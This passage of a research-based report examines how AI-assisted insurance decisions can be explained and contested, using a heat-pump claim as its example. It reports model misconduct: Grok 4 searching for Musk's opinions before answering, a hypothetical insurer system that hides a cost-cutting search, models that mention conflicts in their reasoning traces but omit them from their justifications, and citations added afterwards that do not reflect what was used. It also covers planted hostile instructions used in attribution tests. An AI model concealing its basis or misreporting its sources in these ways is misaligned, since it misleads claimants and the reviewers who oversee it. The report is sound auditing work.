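The attacking argument in this example uses the same unsourced figure of 15 years as before, now with a score of 0.6. The model wrote the argument from its parametric knowledge, and the score has no source either. Freedman and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the knowledge embedded in the language models to rate the arguments. A system can therefore disclose all of its arithmetic without disclosing what its arguments and scores are based on.

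Their own results suggest that this matters. They tested ArgLLMs on true-or-false claims adapted from existing question sets, including medical exam questions. With GPT-4o, the largest model they used, asking directly for an answer gave 85% accuracy on the medical claims, and the best argumentation version reached 83%. But in that version, the model also rated the claim itself before the formula took the arguments into account. When the claim started from a neutral 0.5, so that only the written arguments counted, accuracy fell to between 74% and 76%. A good part of the performance therefore came from an initial rating that the system gives no argument for.

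The owner still seems better off with this display. The original letter did not mention the 15 years, whereas here she can read about them and dispute the weight they were given. The displayed scores also determine the result, so the arithmetic is faithful in that limited sense. But it doesn't explain why the model chose 0.6, and an insurer should not present the display as though it did.

Retrieved documents can replace some of what the model would otherwise supply. *ArgRAG* (Zhu, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) builds the arguments from retrieved passages and computes the result with a fixed formula. In its example, about coffee, the claim and the passages all start with a score of 0.5, so the model cannot favour one passage by scoring it higher. The system still has to determine which passages support the claim and which attack it. A drawback of equal starting scores is that a sales page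 begins with the same weight as a laboratory test.

### ArgEval and its experiments

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system in which the model writes the arguments before any case arrives. The model reads policy documents, lists the possible decisions, and writes scored arguments for and against each one, along with the conditions under which each argument applies. When a case comes in, the model only extracts its facts. Software removes the arguments whose conditions the case doesn't meet, and DF-QuAD computes a score for each option. This is close to the design in which a published rule decides, except that a model has drafted the rule.

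The researchers tried it with two language models on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They used four clinical guidelines and nine treatments, and generated 360 short patient descriptions by combining different ages, tumour locations and other characteristics. An oncologist advised on and reviewed the rules that determined the correct labels: recommended, maybe recommended or not recommended.

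| Method | Share of scores matching the label |
|---|---|
| Asking the model directly | 86.3% and 87.8% |
| ArgEval, best version | 88.2% |
| ArgEval, worst version | 44.3% |
| ArgEval, a middling version before a challenge | 80.1% |
| The same version after the challenge | 87.8% |

The best version did about as well as a direct question, with far less computation. The spread between versions is more worrying for anyone who wants to deploy such a system. Dejl and colleagues say the versions differ so much because a flaw in the general arguments affects every later case. The matching is also lenient because the score bands overlap. A score of 0.6, for example, counts as correct for both "recommended" and "maybe recommended".

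For the challenge, the researchers picked an elderly patient for whom the middling version had ranked an unsuitable, more intensive course of radiotherapy too high. They raised the scores of the arguments against that course and lowered the scores of those in its favour. Surgery also ranked too high. The arguments correctly stated when surgery is inadvisable, but the extraction step had not inferred that a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain, met those conditions. The researchers fixed this error by rewriting the descriptions of two items on the extraction form. Even a model that only extracts facts may need knowledge from outside the file, and it can fail by not applying it.

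These corrections improved the results across the full set of patients because all cases share the same arguments. The researchers call this global contestability. In the heat pump example, one owner's successful challenge to the 15 years would also correct the payments of later claimants, who might never have noticed the figure. A bad correction would spread just as widely, so an insurer would need to test each change on other claims first, and someone with authority over the policy should approve it.

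It is less clear how far the experiment's results apply to decisions that are hard to put into rules. The correct labels came from rules that experts could already state and software could have applied directly. ArgEval would be most useful where no such rules exist, but its accuracy would be harder to measure there. Its arguments do have a clear advantage over those a model writes afresh for each case, because people can read and correct ArgEval's arguments before they affect anyone. Until somebody has done that and taken responsibility for the scores, the organisation should treat the scores as unsourced assumptions.

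### What to record

Whichever design the insurer chooses, it needs a record of each decision that someone else could later use to work out what happened. The record should cover everything that went into the model and everything that came out, because a list of citations isn't enough.

| What to keep | Why a reviewer may need it |
|---|---|
| The operator's instructions, in the exact version used | They may contain a rule for deductions that the policy does not mention |
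| Stored notes about the customer | A note from an earlier claim may have affected this one |
| Search queries | They show what the system looked for, and what it never looked for |
| Every retrieved passage, as text, with its source and date | An uncited passage may have mattered, and web pages change |
| Tool calls, meaning requests by the model to other software such as a calculator or a database, and their results | A wrong result may come from the other software |
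| The exact model version and its settings | Nobody can repeat the decision without them |
| The output, including intermediate values and any reasoning trace the provider returns | The 15 years would be here, if the design makes it a separate value |
| Changes by staff, with names and times | They show whether a person really reviewed the result |

In the heat-pump case, a complete record would contain all five passages, including the assessor's note that the decision never cites. The insurer could then show that the service life in the output appears nowhere in the input, which is the closest it can come to documenting parametric knowledge. It could not show this with an incomplete record, because the figure might have been in a part that nobody kept.

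Software should write this record automatically, in a form that staff cannot alter without being detected. Moreira and colleagues include retention, granularity and auditability in their scale for rating how contestable a system is. All of these are much easier to build in at the start than to add after a complaint.

### Pages that AI search reads but does not credit

AI search systems can retrieve far more sources than they cite. *The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used logs of about 14,000 real conversations from spring 2025 to compare the relevant pages each system visited with the pages it credited in its answer. Perplexity's Sonar models visited around ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four. Google's Gemini models gave no clickable source in 92% of their answers. Gemini produced 34% of its responses, and OpenAI's GPT-4o models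 24% of theirs, without explicitly fetching any online content, even though the systems were in search mode.

The researchers were mainly concerned about websites that receive no credit for their work. For a person contesting a decision, the figures mean that a list of cited pages may omit most of what the system retrieved, and that a system advertised as searching the web may have answered from its weights. The percentages come from models that their makers have since replaced, so they don't describe products on sale in late 2026. The study also assumed that every page in a log was relevant, but some uncited pages may have had no effect on the answer and so would not be part of its basis.

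GPT-4o had almost no gap between the pages in its logs and the pages it cited, apparently the best result. Strauss and colleagues think this is because the logs included only some of the pages, not because GPT-4o credited its sources better. About 7% of the links in its answers were missing from the logs, which suggests that the logs were incomplete, although the model may have recalled some of those links from training.

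An organisation that buys search as part of a hosted model may receive an incomplete log and have no way of telling. If it runs the search itself and passes the results to the model, it can record every passage, though this takes more work to set up. An organisation that prefers the hosted version should at least secure full search logs in the contract, and should not describe the provider's log as complete unless the provider has confirmed that it is. Strauss and colleagues recommend that providers disclose full search traces and citation logs in a standard format.

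### What Grok 4 searched for

In July 2025, users of Grok 4, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, found that it sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. In *Grok*, Willison (2025), an independent researcher, describes reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked the chatbot which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. Grok searched the social network X for "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Hamas OR Gaza)". Willison could see this because the product displayed its searches.

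A record of the operator's instructions would probably not have explained why Grok 4 searched for Musk's views. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), Grok had no official instruction to follow them. xAI, quoted in Willison (2025), said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order to align itself with the company. Outsiders can't fully check that explanation, but anyone who saw the query could tell what Grok had searched for.

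An insurer's system could do something similar. If a claim is unclear, it might search for what the insurer has said about keeping payments down, then cite only the policy. The letter to the owner would cite the policy correctly but not mention the search. A reviewer would see the search in the query log. This is the best reason to log queries separately from results, since a query can matter even if the search finds nothing.

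xAI changed Grok's instructions within days and published the details. That was a sensible response, but it also meant that someone who wanted to contest an earlier answer could no longer expect the same question to trigger the same search. Without a record from the time, only screenshots would remain.

### Why running the case again can fail

Language models often fail the reproducibility condition that Landau and colleagues set. At each step, the model computes probabilities for the possible next pieces of text, and the software usually picks one at random, favouring the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely pieces. Dejl and colleagues ran their models at a temperature of 1.0, which leaves a lot of room for chance, because this setting was recommended for one of the models and because current reasoning models can get stuck in loops at low temperatures.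 The formula in an argumentation system always gives the same result for the same scores, but the model may write different arguments and scores on the next run.

Setting the temperature to zero removes the deliberate randomness. Small differences between runs can still remain, because a server handles many requests together and may round numbers differently depending on what else it is processing. A tiny difference early in a long answer can change the rest of it.

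A replay that fails to reproduce a decision can still be useful evidence. Suppose the insurer runs the heat-pump claim 20 times with unchanged inputs and gets €1,500 in 13 runs, €2,250 in six and €750 in one. The owner's payment depended partly on luck, and the insurer could hardly defend 15 years as *the* normal service life. If the insurer had fixed the random choices in advance, all 20 runs might have given €1,500. That would make the result repeatable but no less arbitrary, because a slight change in the claim's wording might still change the figure. Repeatability is useful, but an insurer that reports it should also report how much the results vary with the randomness switched back on.

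Providers of hosted models retire old versions, so a challenge to a decision may reach a reviewer after the model can no longer be run. The provider may also have changed the instructions or the search index used with the model. Landau and colleagues want agencies to use version control and keep thorough records, including the parameters of their models. An organisation can do this if it runs a model whose weights it holds. With a closed hosted model, it can only ask the provider to guarantee access for a set period, which should be at least as long as the period for challenges.

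For these reasons, the record has to be good enough to use without a replay. The extraction design helps most with this. If the record contains the price, the age and the service life, a reviewer can recalculate the payment years later without a model. The reviewer would only need to check those values against the original documents.

### Logging under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires some of this for high-risk systems. Under Article 12, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and the deployer monitor the system. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control, and Article 26 gives deployers a similar duty. Both must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise.

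The Act largely leaves open what the logs must contain. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, including when each use took place, which database the system searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. The Act has no comparable list for a system that assesses benefit claims, so a deployer could argue that it complied even if it kept no record of the passages the system retrieved but did not cite. Deployers also have to keep only the logs "under their control", and a deployer may never receive the search log of a hosted model.

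All three articles are in the postponed part of the Act and apply to Annex III systems only from December 2027. Even then, they will not cover the heat-pump claim. The insurer would have to keep its record for other reasons, such as answering the owner's questions and defending the payment in court.

The organisation also cannot keep everything forever, because the record contains personal data, which the GDPR allows organisations to store only as long as their purpose requires. If the purpose is to let people contest decisions, six months may be too short. It would be sensible to keep the record until the owner can no longer bring a claim, lock it against other uses in the meantime, and suspend deletion once she has complained.

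## Separating supplied text from what the model already knew

With a complete record, the insurer can see that none of the five passages contains the figure of 15 years. But it can't tell whether the model inferred the figure from something in them, such as the assessor's remark about poor maintenance, or whether that remark affected the payment. To find out, the insurer has to change the input and run the model again. Researchers call removing part of the input an ablation.

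Four tests are useful: asking without the passages, removing one passage at a time, removing random subsets, and changing a fact. In each test, the insurer should use the recorded model version, instructions and settings. It should also run each version of the input repeatedly, say 20 times, because two runs of the same input may differ by chance.

The insurer also has to test the right part of the output. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." A test that holds the first sentence fixed and looks for the source of the second may find none, even though the age comes from a passage with the birth date. Similarly, a test that holds "service life: 15 years" fixed and examines the €1,500 would not show where the service life came from, so the insurer has to test the service life itself.

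### Asking without the passages

The simplest test is to ask the model for the normal service life of a heat pump without giving it any passages. If it still answers 15 years, it can produce the figure from its weights alone. If it gives a different number each time, the figure in the decision more likely came from the passages.

The operator's instructions and the stored notes about the customer may also contain a figure, so the insurer should repeat the test without them. It should also try several wordings of the question, since *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) notes that the same model can give different answers when a question is phrased differently.

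This test shows what the model can answer from memory, but the model may still rely on the passages when it has them. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) measured how often it does. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answer questions from five retrieved passages, then changed a number or date in those passages to see whether the answer changed to match. In 220 of the cases with a clear result, the model could produce the original value without the passages. It followed the changed passages in 191 of these cases and gave the original value in the other 29 (13%). When it could not produce the value without the passages, it gave the original value in only 3% of cases.

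### Removing one passage at a time

In a leave-one-out test, the insurer removes one passage from the file and runs the claim again, then puts the passage back and removes the next. If removing a passage consistently changes the decision, the decision depended on that passage, given everything else in the file.

With five passages, this takes only five extra versions of the input. Long files require more computation, and *AttriBoT* (2024) offers shortcuts such as using a smaller model in place of the original and discarding unpromising parts of the file early.

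Deleting a passage can remove more information than the tester intended. If the assessor's note is the only passage that identifies the type of heat pump, deleting it may change the model's estimate of the service life because the type is missing, rather than because the remark about maintenance is. The insurer could check this by deleting only the sentence about maintenance.

If the answer stays the same after a passage is removed, that is much weaker evidence than if it changes. The passage may have been irrelevant, or another passage or the model's weights may have supplied the same information.

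### Removing random subsets

ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues developed, removes many different combinations of passages and estimates each passage's effect from all the results together. It usually works on sentences, but the steps are the same for whole passages:

1. For each passage, decide at random whether to keep it, with a probability of one half.
2. Give the model only the passages that remain, and compute the probability p that it would produce the original answer.
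3. Convert that probability into log odds, g = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). The log odds are 0 when p is 50%, and they have no upper or lower limit, which makes them easier to fit with a straight line.
4. Repeat this for many combinations, then fit a linear formula to the results.

The formula for a file with d passages is

g(v) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where each v is 1 if the passage was present and 0 if it was not. The fitting procedure, known as LASSO, chooses b and the weights w to minimise

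average squared error + λ × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The second term is a penalty that pushes small weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because most answers depend on only a few passages. Each passage's score is its weight in the fitted formula (not a weight in the language model). The constant b estimates the log odds with no passages, so it should roughly match the log odds measured by asking the model without them.

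Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that 32 random combinations were enough in their experiments, including one with a context of 98 sentences. They also tried 64, 128 and 256, which can improve the scores further. With 32 combinations, explaining an answer takes about 32 times as much computation as producing it.

Researchers measure accuracy by removing new random combinations of sources and checking how well the formula ranks their effects, with a rank correlation of 1 being perfect. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports that ContextCite on Llama 3 8B scored 0.97 for questions about a Wikipedia article, 0.87 for questions that require several documents, and 0.94 for news summaries. On the larger Qwen3 32B, it scored 0.90, 0.77 and 0.85. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted hostile instructions in documents, and ContextCite ranked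 the planted text as most influential more than 95% of the time, though two of their sets had only about 20 examples each.

These results show that the method is good at predicting the effect of removing text. They don't measure whether it can tell if a fact came from the text, and it does far worse at that, as the cases below show.

Many hosted models do not return the probabilities that ContextCite needs. An insurer can estimate each one by running the model 20 times and counting how often it answers 15 years. Five passages can be included or left out in only 32 combinations, so the insurer could test them all in 640 runs instead of testing a random sample.

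### Changing a fact

The insurer can also keep every passage but change what one of them states. If it raises the invoice price from €4,500 to €6,000 and the system still assumes 15 years, the payment should rise from €1,500 to €2,000, which would show that the system is using the invoice.

Abbas and colleagues used this test on six open models with 0.5 billion to 15 billion weights. They classed an answer as contextual if it used the false value and as parametric if it kept the original. They left out roughly a fifth of cases because the answer contained neither value. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers were parametric, depending on the model. The share generally rose with size among the five Qwen models, but Llama 3.1 8B had about twice the share of the Qwen model closest to it in size. No one has shown that the percentages hold for much larger models.

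At first the researchers changed passages but not titles, so a model could read the correct year in the heading "2016 Summer Olympics" while the text below gave 2029. Correcting this mistake roughly halved the share of answers that seemed to come from memory. An insurer would make the same mistake if it rewrote the assessor's note but kept a file name such as "neglected pump".

The size of the change also matters. When Abbas and colleagues moved a date by two to five years, Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases, compared with 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. A file that gives heat pumps a life of 80 years would therefore mostly test how the model handles absurd files, so a figure of 20 or 12 is a better choice.

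This test still uses an edited file, and as Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, a model may reject the edited passage even if it used the real one. But the test comes closest to what a person contesting a decision needs to know. She will challenge it by showing that some fact differs from what the file states, and the test shows whether such a difference would change the outcome.

### Passages that repeat each other

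Duplicates can make leave-one-out tests fail completely. Suppose a file contains two copies of a table that lists the lifespan of heat pumps as 20 years. The model answers "20 years" with 95% probability if it receives at least one copy, and 5% if it receives neither. Removing either copy alone doesn't change the probability, so both copies get a score of zero, even though the answer depends almost entirely on the table.

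Testing all combinations does better because it includes the case in which both copies are missing. The log odds are +2.94 when at least one copy is present and −2.94 when neither is. Fitting the linear formula to the four combinations, ignoring the penalty, gives each copy a weight of 2.94 and b a value of −1.47. The formula correctly shows that both copies matter, but it gets the sizes of their effects wrong. It predicts a 19% chance of "20 years" with neither copy, when the true figure is 5%.

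More copies make this worse. With six copies, a random combination has a 1 in 64 chance of leaving them all out, so more likely than not, none of 32 random combinations will do so. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expected that repeated information would break the linear formula, and they suggest testing the formula's predictions on a few held-out combinations. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) compared leave-one-out with a method that averages a passage's effect over many combinations of the others, and found leave-one-out less accurate but reasonable when computation is limited.

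*One Fact, Many Places* (2026) shows that the problem is common in long documents. It compares hiding only the place where a fact was supposed to be with hiding every copy of the fact. The results differed by more than 22 percentage points in every comparison, while hiding random lines of the same area produced changes of between 3.7% and 10.1%. Search makes duplicates likely, because passages that state the same fact tend to match the same query. For half of the questions whose answer had a copy on another page, the top five search results included both pages.

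The remedy is to read the file, group the passages that state the same fact, and remove each group as a whole. In the heat-pump case, if a claims handler's summary had repeated the assessor's finding, the insurer would have had to remove both.

### When a passage and the training agree

A model's weights can contain the same information as a passage, and removing the passage leaves that information in place. Suppose the insurer's file had included an industry table that gives heat pumps 15 years. The insurer removes the table, but the system still answers 15 because that figure is also in its weights. A low score can therefore mean that a passage was irrelevant or that the model already had the information.

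Trinh and colleagues tested this by comparing models before and after training on a known collection of texts. Three of the four methods they examined, including ContextCite, gave the same passages lower scores after the training. The researchers then adapted the methods to sort passages that the training had covered from those that were new. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The methods were not designed for this task, so a better adaptation might do better, but removing text does not look like a promising way to tell the two apart.

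Abbas and colleagues reached a similar result with a different test. They measured how often a method would correctly rank a randomly chosen answer from memory against one from the passages, where guessing at random scores 0.5. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67 across their models, and ContextCite scored 0.51 on the one model they ran it on. The best signals, which compared the model's probabilities with and without the passages at the exact position of the disputed value, scored about 0.79 on average. Even these mostly reflected what the model knew rather than what it had used, and the researchers judged them too inaccurate to act on.

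Better measurement may not settle which source the model used, because sometimes there is no single answer. If the table gives 15 years and the model would have given 15 years without it, the table and the model's prior knowledge were each enough to produce the answer. Philosophers call such an outcome overdetermined. Probes of the model's internal activity, which a later section covers, might show that one source contributed more in a particular run, or that the model used both.

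The owner doesn't need that answer if she knows what would change the payment. Suppose the insurer changes the table's figure to 20 years and the system uses it. She should then challenge the table's figure and supply a better one. If she only persuaded the insurer to remove the table as unreliable, the system would still use 15 years and she would gain nothing. An honest letter would give the table as the source on file and add that the system produces the same figure without it.

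### The four tests on the heat pump

The following counts are invented. Each row shows which service life the system assumed in 20 runs. The counts for the full file are the same as in the replay in the previous section.

| Input | 15 years | 20 years | 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full file | 13 | 6 | 1 |
| No passages | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Without the clause on deductions for age | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Without the invoice | 13 | 7 | 0 |
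| Without the assessor's note | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Without the web article | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Without the unrelated policy clause | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Assessor's note changed to "well maintained" | 14 | 5 | 1 |
| Clause on deductions changed to state 20 years | 0 | 20 | 0 |

With counts this small, a difference of up to about six runs between two rows could easily be due to chance. Only the last row clearly differs from the full file.

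The system gives 15 years in 17 of 20 runs when it has no passages, and it still gives that figure when any single passage is removed. Suppose the insurer also tests all 32 combinations and fits the linear formula. It might get a constant b of 1.1 and five weights close to zero. Log odds of 1.1 correspond to a probability of 75%, so 15 years is the system's usual answer whatever passages it receives. Since no passage contains the figure, the insurer can conclude that it came from the model's training, as far as anyone can establish from outside. The insurer now has evidence that there is no source to disclose for the 15 years.

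The last row shows that the system follows a documented figure in every run, which is good news for the owner. If she persuades the insurer to put 20 years into the file, she will receive €2,250.

The assessor's note needs a more sensitive test, since the decision never cites it and the insurer may want to know whether to mention it in the letter. Removing it made no visible difference, but 20 runs can reveal only a large effect. So the insurer runs the file 200 times with the note and 200 times without it, and gets 15 years in 131 runs with the note and 128 without. With that many runs, a difference of more than about ten percentage points would probably have shown up.

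Removing the note would not settle the matter by itself, because the note and the training might both push towards 15 years, so the insurer also changed the note to "well maintained". The system did not then assume 20 years in most runs, so the letter should not give poor maintenance as a reason for the service life. If the system had assumed 20 years in most runs, the note would have been part of the basis, and the owner would have had good reason to contest the assessor's finding.

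The insurer should run the same checks on the payment as on the service life. A system could assume a service life of 15 years and then deduct a further amount for poor maintenance. If the clause on deductions were removed, the system would have no rule for deducting for age, so the payment would change even though the service life stayed at 15 years.

### Whether models disclose a conflict

The heat-pump file gave no service life for the model to contradict. Suppose instead that the policy listed 8 years, a misprint for 18. The owner would then get nothing for her ten-year-old pump instead of €2,000. If the model answers 15 years without the file, what it learned in training casts doubt on the 8. The system would help her by pointing this out without being asked.

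Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when the supplied text contradicts the model's parametric knowledge, or when supplied passages contradict one another. In *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro disclose such conflicts.

The researchers first made sure that the models knew the correct answers. They drew 150 exam questions on health, psychology and economics, and a language model judged 142 of them suitable for building a plausible conflict. They kept the 86 that each of the five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document.

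For each question, a language model picked the wrong answer people would most easily believe. Another model, which was not told whether the answer was right, wrote a confident passage supporting it. The researchers then turned the passage into a casual social-media post, an encyclopaedia-style article with references, and a formal paper. For comparison, they made matching documents for the correct answers.

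One question was about a man with a stab wound to the chest. The correct treatment was to drain the fluid around his heart, but the false document recommended draining the chest cavity instead and explained away the signs that pointed to the heart.

### Silent and flagged adoption

In the multiple-choice experiment, a model received a false article and a question, and had to write a justification of two to four sentences before choosing an answer. Luo and colleagues used a sample of their own questions and questions from two existing collections. A response counted as flagging the conflict if it explicitly noted a tension between the article's central claim and what the model already knew.

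Only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict, although every prompt contained one. The models also chose the document's wrong answer in most cases, except on FaithEval, one of the existing collections, whose claims are more obviously false. They chose the wrong answer most often on the psychology questions, where they also flagged conflicts least often. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts more often than the other four models.

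Models that flagged a conflict between the document and what they already knew were much more likely to keep the correct answer. The most common failure was what Luo and colleagues call silent adoption, in which a model follows the document without noting any conflict. In flagged adoption, the model points out the conflict but follows the document anyway. Gemini and Qwen did this most visibly.

These two failures affect the owner differently. If the system adopts the misprint without flagging it, the letter will correctly cite the policy for a service life of 8 years. If it flags the figure and adopts it anyway, she still gets nothing at first, but she or a claims handler can see what to check.

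Some models also noted the conflict in their reasoning trace but left it out of their justification. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek mentioned conflicts substantially more often in the trace than in the justification, while Claude did the opposite. An insurer that discards the trace may therefore lose the only warning that the policy contains an error.

### Conflicts in realistic tasks

Luo and colleagues then put the false documents into requests like those people make at work. One low-stakes request was to expand someone's personal study notes on chest injuries, while the high-stakes version was to update an emergency department's protocol. The researchers expected a cautious model to refuse more often and flag more conflicts when the stakes were higher, the document looked more authoritative or the subject was riskier. None of the five models did so consistently, though GPT-5.4 and Qwen came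 closest.

Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes tasks more often than the other models, and when it did carry out a task, it was less likely to flag the conflict. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the false claim. Only these two models complied less often when the stakes were high, and higher stakes barely increased how often any model flagged conflicts. In more formal documents, the models were also less likely to make clear which statements came from the document and which they had added.

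Plausibility had a larger effect. The models flagged the conflict almost every time for the least plausible documents, but only about 25% of the time for the most plausible ones. As plausibility increased, the share of tasks they carried out rose from roughly 80% to nearly all, almost entirely because Sonnet stopped refusing. The models would probably comment on a policy that gave heat pumps 800 years, but might well not comment on one that gave them 8 years, which a busy claims handler is also more likely to miss.

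All of these figures on flagging depend on labels assigned by another model, Claude Opus 4.8, which comes from the same company as Sonnet, one of the models it was judging. The tested models also occasionally flagged a conflict when the document was supposed to be correct, though Luo and colleagues think some of those documents may have contained real errors. The five tested models produced the plausibility scores themselves, without any experts. The broad pattern seems more reliable than small differences between models.

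The experiments also didn't include instructions from an operator. An insurer could tell its system to report any figure in the file that looks wrong. This might work much better, but Luo and colleagues leave that question open. The ability to notice a conflict may also depend on the model's size. In about a quarter of cases in the experiments by Abbas and colleagues, the largest Qwen model reported the false value, gave the true one and objected to the source. The smaller Qwen models almost never did this.

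To find conflicts that the model doesn't report, the insurer can routinely ask it for the service life without supplying the file, then compare the answer with the figure the system used. If the model usually answers 15 and the policy says 8, a person should check the policy for a misprint before the letter goes out. The policy may be right, since insurers can define "normal service life" as they choose within the law, and the model's figure has no source.

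## Citing sources and testing the citations

The owner of the heat pump can't run any of these tests herself. The citations are the part of the letter she gets that she can check without the insurer's help. How far she can rely on them depends partly on how the system produces them.

### How a system comes to cite

In many systems, the model cites sources as it writes. The software numbers the retrieved passages, and the model is instructed to put a passage's number after each sentence that relies on it. The model generates the number as it does any other word, so it can get the number wrong in the same way.

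Other systems add sources after the model has written its answer, using a second step that looks for a passage to match each sentence. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call such citations unfaithful by design, because the second step plays no part in how the model arrived at the answer.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, a standard set of questions and scores for answers with citations, and compared citing sources while writing with adding citations afterward. When ChatGPT received five Wikipedia passages and cited them as it answered ambiguous factual questions, its citations fully supported 73.6% of its sentences. When it answered from its weights alone and a search tool then attached the closest passage to each sentence, the share fell to 26.7%.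 The answers were almost as accurate, but ChatGPT had often written something true that resembled none of the passages.

Writing an answer without the passages seems to do more damage than adding the citations afterward. *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) removed the citations from answers that Llama 3.1 70B had written with passages, then had a much smaller model, trained for the purpose, add new ones. The new citations fully supported somewhat fewer sentences than the originals (54.8% against 61.4%), but a larger share of them were useful (65.9% against 58.1%). They still could not show which passage the larger model had used.

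Developers can also train a model to cite. Cohere, for example, trained its model Command R+ to give answers grounded in supplied documents. *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024) and *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) describe two other training methods. Both papers measure success with the ALCE scores. A model can score well on these by citing any passage that supports the sentence, whether or not it used that passage.

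### Citation recall and precision

ALCE scores an answer sentence by sentence. An automatic judge, itself a language model, decides whether a text supports a sentence.

- **Citation recall** is 1 for a sentence if it has at least one citation and the cited passages, taken together, fully support it. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.
- **Citation precision** is 0 for every citation in a sentence whose recall is 0. In a supported sentence, a citation also gets 0 if its passage does not support the sentence alone and the other cited passages support it without that one. Every other citation gets 1. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

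Suppose the insurer's letter has four sentences and cites numbered passages in the file. Passage 1 is the clause on deductions for age, passage 2 is the invoice, passage 4 is the web article, and passage 5 is the unrelated clause.

| Sentence | Passages cited | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heat pump cost €4,500. | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| The owner bought it in 2016, so the policy requires a deduction for age. | 1, 2, 5 | 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
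| Heat pumps normally last 15 years. | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| The payment is therefore €1,500. | 1, 2 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The second sentence needs both the clause and the invoice, since the clause contains no date and the invoice contains no deduction. The unrelated clause adds no support. The third sentence fails because the web article doesn't include a lifespan. The fourth also fails. Its arithmetic is right, but the clause and the invoice lead to €1,500 only if the service life is 15 years. Recall is 2 ÷ 4 = 50%, and precision is 3 ÷ 7 = 43%.

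Suppose the insurer replaces the third sentence with "We assumed a service life of 15 years and have no source for it", and cites nothing. Recall stays at 50%, because a sentence without a citation scores 0, and precision rises only to 3 ÷ 6 = 50%. This is the most useful change the insurer could make to the letter, but it barely affects the scores, so the insurer should count admitted assumptions separately.

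Average recall can also be high when the fact that matters to a particular decision has no source. A letter with 20 well-sourced sentences about the policy and one unsourced sentence giving the service life on which the decision depends would have a recall of 95%.

The automatic judge makes mistakes as well. Gao and colleagues found that it agreed with human annotators on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. Some of the disagreements arose because it can't recognise partial support. According to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), later methods use general language models as judges or score each claim within a sentence separately. Scoring by claim would suit the second sentence of the letter, which makes one claim about the purchase and another about the policy.

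### Correct citations that are unfaithful

The insurer could find an industry table that gives heat pumps 15 years and cite it in the last two sentences. This would raise its recall to 100% without changing the decision. The citations would be correct but unfaithful, since the system never received the table.

Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited document was among those the model received, supports the statement, and causally affected it. They call it post-rationalisation when a model recalls an answer from training and then picks a document that agrees. The owner would gain nothing by refuting a document picked this way.

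### The planting test

Wallat and colleagues reasoned that a faithful citation should stay where it is when someone adds irrelevant text to the file and the answer doesn't change. They tested this on Command R+, which has 104 billion weights, with real users' questions and passages from Wikipedia:

1. The model answers a question from five passages and cites them.
2. The researchers take a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different document.
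3. The model answers the question again with the altered document in its context.
4. The researchers check whether it now cites the altered document for that phrase.

When the phrase was planted in a document from outside the original set, the model cited that document in 12% of cases. The figure was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but had not cited, and 55% for documents that it had already cited for something else.

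These raw rates measure how often the model cited the altered document, but not how often it would have cited it without the planted words.

### The test with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with a control, which is a second run on the same passages without the planted words. They subtract one rate from the other:

effect of planting = P(model cites the passage | words planted) − P(model cites the passage | words not planted)

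Researchers told Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, to answer only from five numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. From each cited sentence, they copied the four consecutive words with the most letters in total and added them to the end of a retrieved passage that the sentence did not cite.

In one case the model answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in its context.

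| Question set | Source of passages | Cited after planting | Cited in the control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Wikipedia | 52 of 371 | 0 | 14.0% |
| QAMPARI | Wikipedia | 29 of 319 | 0 | 9.1% |
| HAGRID | Wikipedia | 64 of 433 | 0 | 14.8% |
| RAGTruth | Web pages | 25 of 864 | 0 | 2.9% |

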